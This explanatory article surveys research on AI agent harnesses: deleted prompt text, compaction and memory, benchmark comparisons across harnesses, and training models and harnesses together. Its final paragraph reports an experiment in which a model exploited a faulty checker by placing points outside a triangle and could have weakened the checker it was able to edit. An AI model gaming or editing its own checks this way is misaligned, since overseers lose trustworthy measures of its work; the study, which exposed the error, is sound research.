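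Running an older and a newer model with both the long and the short prompt would narrow down the explanation. Suppose the older model scores 60% with the long prompt and 50% with the short one, while the newer model scores 80% with either. Then the deleted text helped the older model but doesn't help the newer one. If the older model instead scores 60% with both prompts, the text helped neither model on those tests. Anthropic's post gives a result only for the newer models.

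Even the full comparison wouldn't show why the newer model can do without the text, because successive models differ in size, training data and training inside the harness. To isolate internalisation, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the old instructions and one without, and test both with the short prompt.

### Memory between calls

Training can change how a model uses a harness component without removing the component, as with compaction, the step in which OpenAI's Codex shortens a long conversation. McAteer quotes the launch announcement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which OpenAI described the model as "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction". Such training can teach a model what to keep and how to continue from the shortened version, but a program still has to store that version and put it into the next context.

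The benefit of this kind of memory can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on it was only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model's score on the public games tripled, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens, when compaction and retained reasoning were turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier reasoning available on later turns. McAteer gives the two scores as 13.3% and 38.3%. The weights were the same in both runs, so the settings account for the whole difference.

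OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* points out that OpenAI had not used the official harness. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, acknowledged that parity between companies could be a problem but found different settings acceptable if developers clearly report them and their cost.

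A much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, still benefited from a change of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In a harness that preserved its reasoning and used compaction, it scored 99.9%, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000. The 37-point gain is larger than GPT-5.6 Sol's 25-point gain, though the two models played different sets of games.

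A model works out the mechanics of a new game during the task, so earlier training cannot store that information in the weights, but training can improve the notes the model writes for itself. GPT-6 Astra recorded the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, which may partly explain its high score in the standard harness.

Permissions have also stayed outside the model. McAteer expects models to absorb most of the harness but not permissions, because a limit that exists only in the model's weights no longer constrains the model.

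| Component | What developers did or found | What remains outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Style rules, tool examples, repeated instructions | Anthropic deleted many of them | Shorter, more general instructions |
| Review and verification instructions | Anthropic moved them into skills | The skills, loaded when needed |
| Notes from earlier sessions | Claude saves them without a user's command | The stored notes |
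| Compaction | OpenAI trained a model to work with it | The program that replaces the context |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | Keeping it raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 | The stored reasoning |
| Permissions | Claude Code applies permission rules | The rules and the program that enforces them |

### How much the choice of harness still matters

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in six harnesses on 106 practical tasks. One task is to apply a policy document to a sales table, leave out returned items, and write a data file and a Word memo with matching totals. The average score across all eight models ranged from 52.4 in the OpenClaw harness to 76.2 in NanoBot. McAteer mistakenly presents this as the range for a single model.

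The score multiplies task completion by another model's rating of how the agent worked, and falls to zero if the agent breaks a security rule. Completion alone ranged from 60.0% to 81.6%, so most of the gap doesn't depend on that rating. NanoBot, a lightweight harness, used the fewest tokens of the six, so the results don't favour more elaborate harnesses. The most common problem among failed runs, found in 36.4% of them, was output in the wrong form, such as a malformed file or missing rows.

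Stronger models had higher averages and varied less between harnesses. The differences between harnesses were large in data analysis and small in office communication. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested how well agents organise scattered information and found average harness effects of −0.7 to +0.6 points, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The models' averages differed by up to 27.2 points.

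Harnesses fitted to one kind of task can help far more. In *Self-Harness* (2026), automated edits to the harness raised GLM-5's score on AppWorld, a set of tasks across several apps, from 44.4% to 85.0% without changing the model's weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

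Most of that gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sending each type of question to its own procedure and enforcing the answer format. On one test, the best harnesses reduced the questions to fixed rules. A model could probably learn many such rules, but Qian and colleagues did not train GPT-5.4-mini, so there is no evidence yet that training would internalise the gain. Anthropic's deletions were from a general-purpose prompt, which explains how they could be harmless even though specialised harnesses still help so much.

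### Which models benefit most

If models absorb harnesses as they improve, the strongest models should gain the least from them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating the ability to improve a harness from the ability to use the improvements. One model attempted batches of tasks, and an editing model read the records of those attempts and rewrote the harness's skills and, on one benchmark, its prompts and memories. Neither model's weights changed.

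The choice of editing model made little difference. Averaged over three task-solving models, the gains from the best and worst of seven editors differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 kept leaving out a necessary filter and scored 0.67. Skills written by Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 described the same steps, and either one raised the score to 1.

The choice of task-solving model mattered much more. In the table, each gain is the best of three, one for each of three editing models:

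| Task-solving model | Software issues solved before editing (%) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (software issues), points | Gain on MCP-Atlas (tool use), points | Gain on SkillsBench (varied tasks), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
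| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

On software issues, mid-strength models gained most. Lin and colleagues suggest that strong models had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, since Qwen3-235B's gain equals 24% of the issues it had previously failed, while Opus 4.6's equals 10%. The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, where Haiku 4.5 gained most and Qwen3-235B least. Taking the best of three results also inflates the gains somewhat, which matters most where the gains are small.

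Weak models often failed to use the harness. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs and followed it in only 14% of those. Opus 4.6 loaded a skill in 96% of its runs and followed it in 76% of those. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them in only 35% of cases. A model therefore has to be good at following long instructions before written skills help it much, so general improvement can at first make a harness more valuable.

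A comparison within one model family does show the benefit shrinking. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the lead of OpenCode, a full coding harness, over the much simpler mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. The newer model may have internalised some of what OpenCode provides, or it may just be better at programming.

Chance can exaggerate this relationship, because a model that happens to score low in the simple harness will appear to gain too much from the fuller one. After correcting for this across 12 models and four full harnesses, *MultiVerse* (2026) found that a model scoring ten points lower in the simple harness gained only about 0.65 points more from a full one, and that a low score didn't reliably predict which models would benefit. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found that better models don't always need less structure, since a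 leading chat model did best with a light harness and a leading reasoning model with a strict one. A strong model can also do worse with a harness fitted to a weaker model, as GPT-5.5 did in the Stanford legal harness.

### Dependence on the training harness

A model trained inside one harness may learn habits that work only there. OpenCode, for example, couldn't parse most tool calls from the model trained on OpenHands traces. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for training in many small harnesses, all built from one minimal loop but with varied prompts, tools and context management.

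Le and colleagues found no significant improvement in a minimal harness left out of training. They also compared two ways of assigning credit to 5,543 recorded attempts from four coding harnesses. One method compares attempts only within each harness, and the other compares them across harnesses. If every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B, the model learns nothing from the rewards under the first method, because all attempts within a harness have the same reward. The second method reinforces the actions that worked in A, which may depend on A's tools.

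The two methods changed the starting checkpoint's score by only −0.03 and +0.13 points with eight attempts per issue in the minimal harness. Le and colleagues also examined how the model worked, comparing how often it searched, edited, ran tests and so on. Switching harness changed these frequencies at least 59 times as much as training did, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

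This is weak evidence about transfer, however, because training added less than one point even in the four harnesses it used, which left little to transfer. The average success rate in the best of those harnesses was only 9.27%. Le and colleagues also did not train a comparison model in just one harness, so their experiment can't show whether training in a variety of harnesses reduces a model's dependence on them.

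Commercial models don't seem to depend much on their makers' harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared pairings of models and harnesses on three benchmarks. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of them but did worse than OpenHands on the third, and GPT never got its highest score in Codex. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.4 also did slightly better in NanoBot than in Codex. Other weaknesses in the makers' harnesses could still be masking some dependence. The choice of harness can also change which model ranks higher. On one benchmark, Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but lost to it in the other three configurable harnesses, by up to 30 points.

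### Training the model and harness together

Some researchers improve the harness and the model in turn instead of removing the harness. In *HarnessX* (2026), AI agents read records of failed attempts and edit the harness, and the same records then serve as training data for the model. TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook* explains that both steps are needed because a better harness stops helping when the model can't use what it offers, and training stops helping when the harness never prompts the behaviour that training should reward.

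Improving the harness alone raised scores by an average of 14.5 points over 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On the household game ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. Training the model as well added another 4.7%. *HarnessX* attributes the extra gain to the model internalising strategies from successive versions of the harness. But both systems in this comparison keep an improved harness, so the gain could equally come from the model learning to use its harness better. Testing the trained model in a minimal harness would distinguish the two explanations.

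In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let one Qwen3-8B model both solve problems and edit parts of its own harness. One problem was to place 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The results plateaued with frozen weights but kept improving when the model continued to train.

Luo and colleagues deliberately started with a faulty checker that didn't test whether the points lay inside the triangle. The model placed the points far outside it, and the checker gave this a score of 0.027 when the correct score was 0. A separate evaluator that the model couldn't edit exposed the error, and the model then added the missing test to the checker. Without that evaluator, the model could have raised its reward by weakening the checker instead of finding better solutions.
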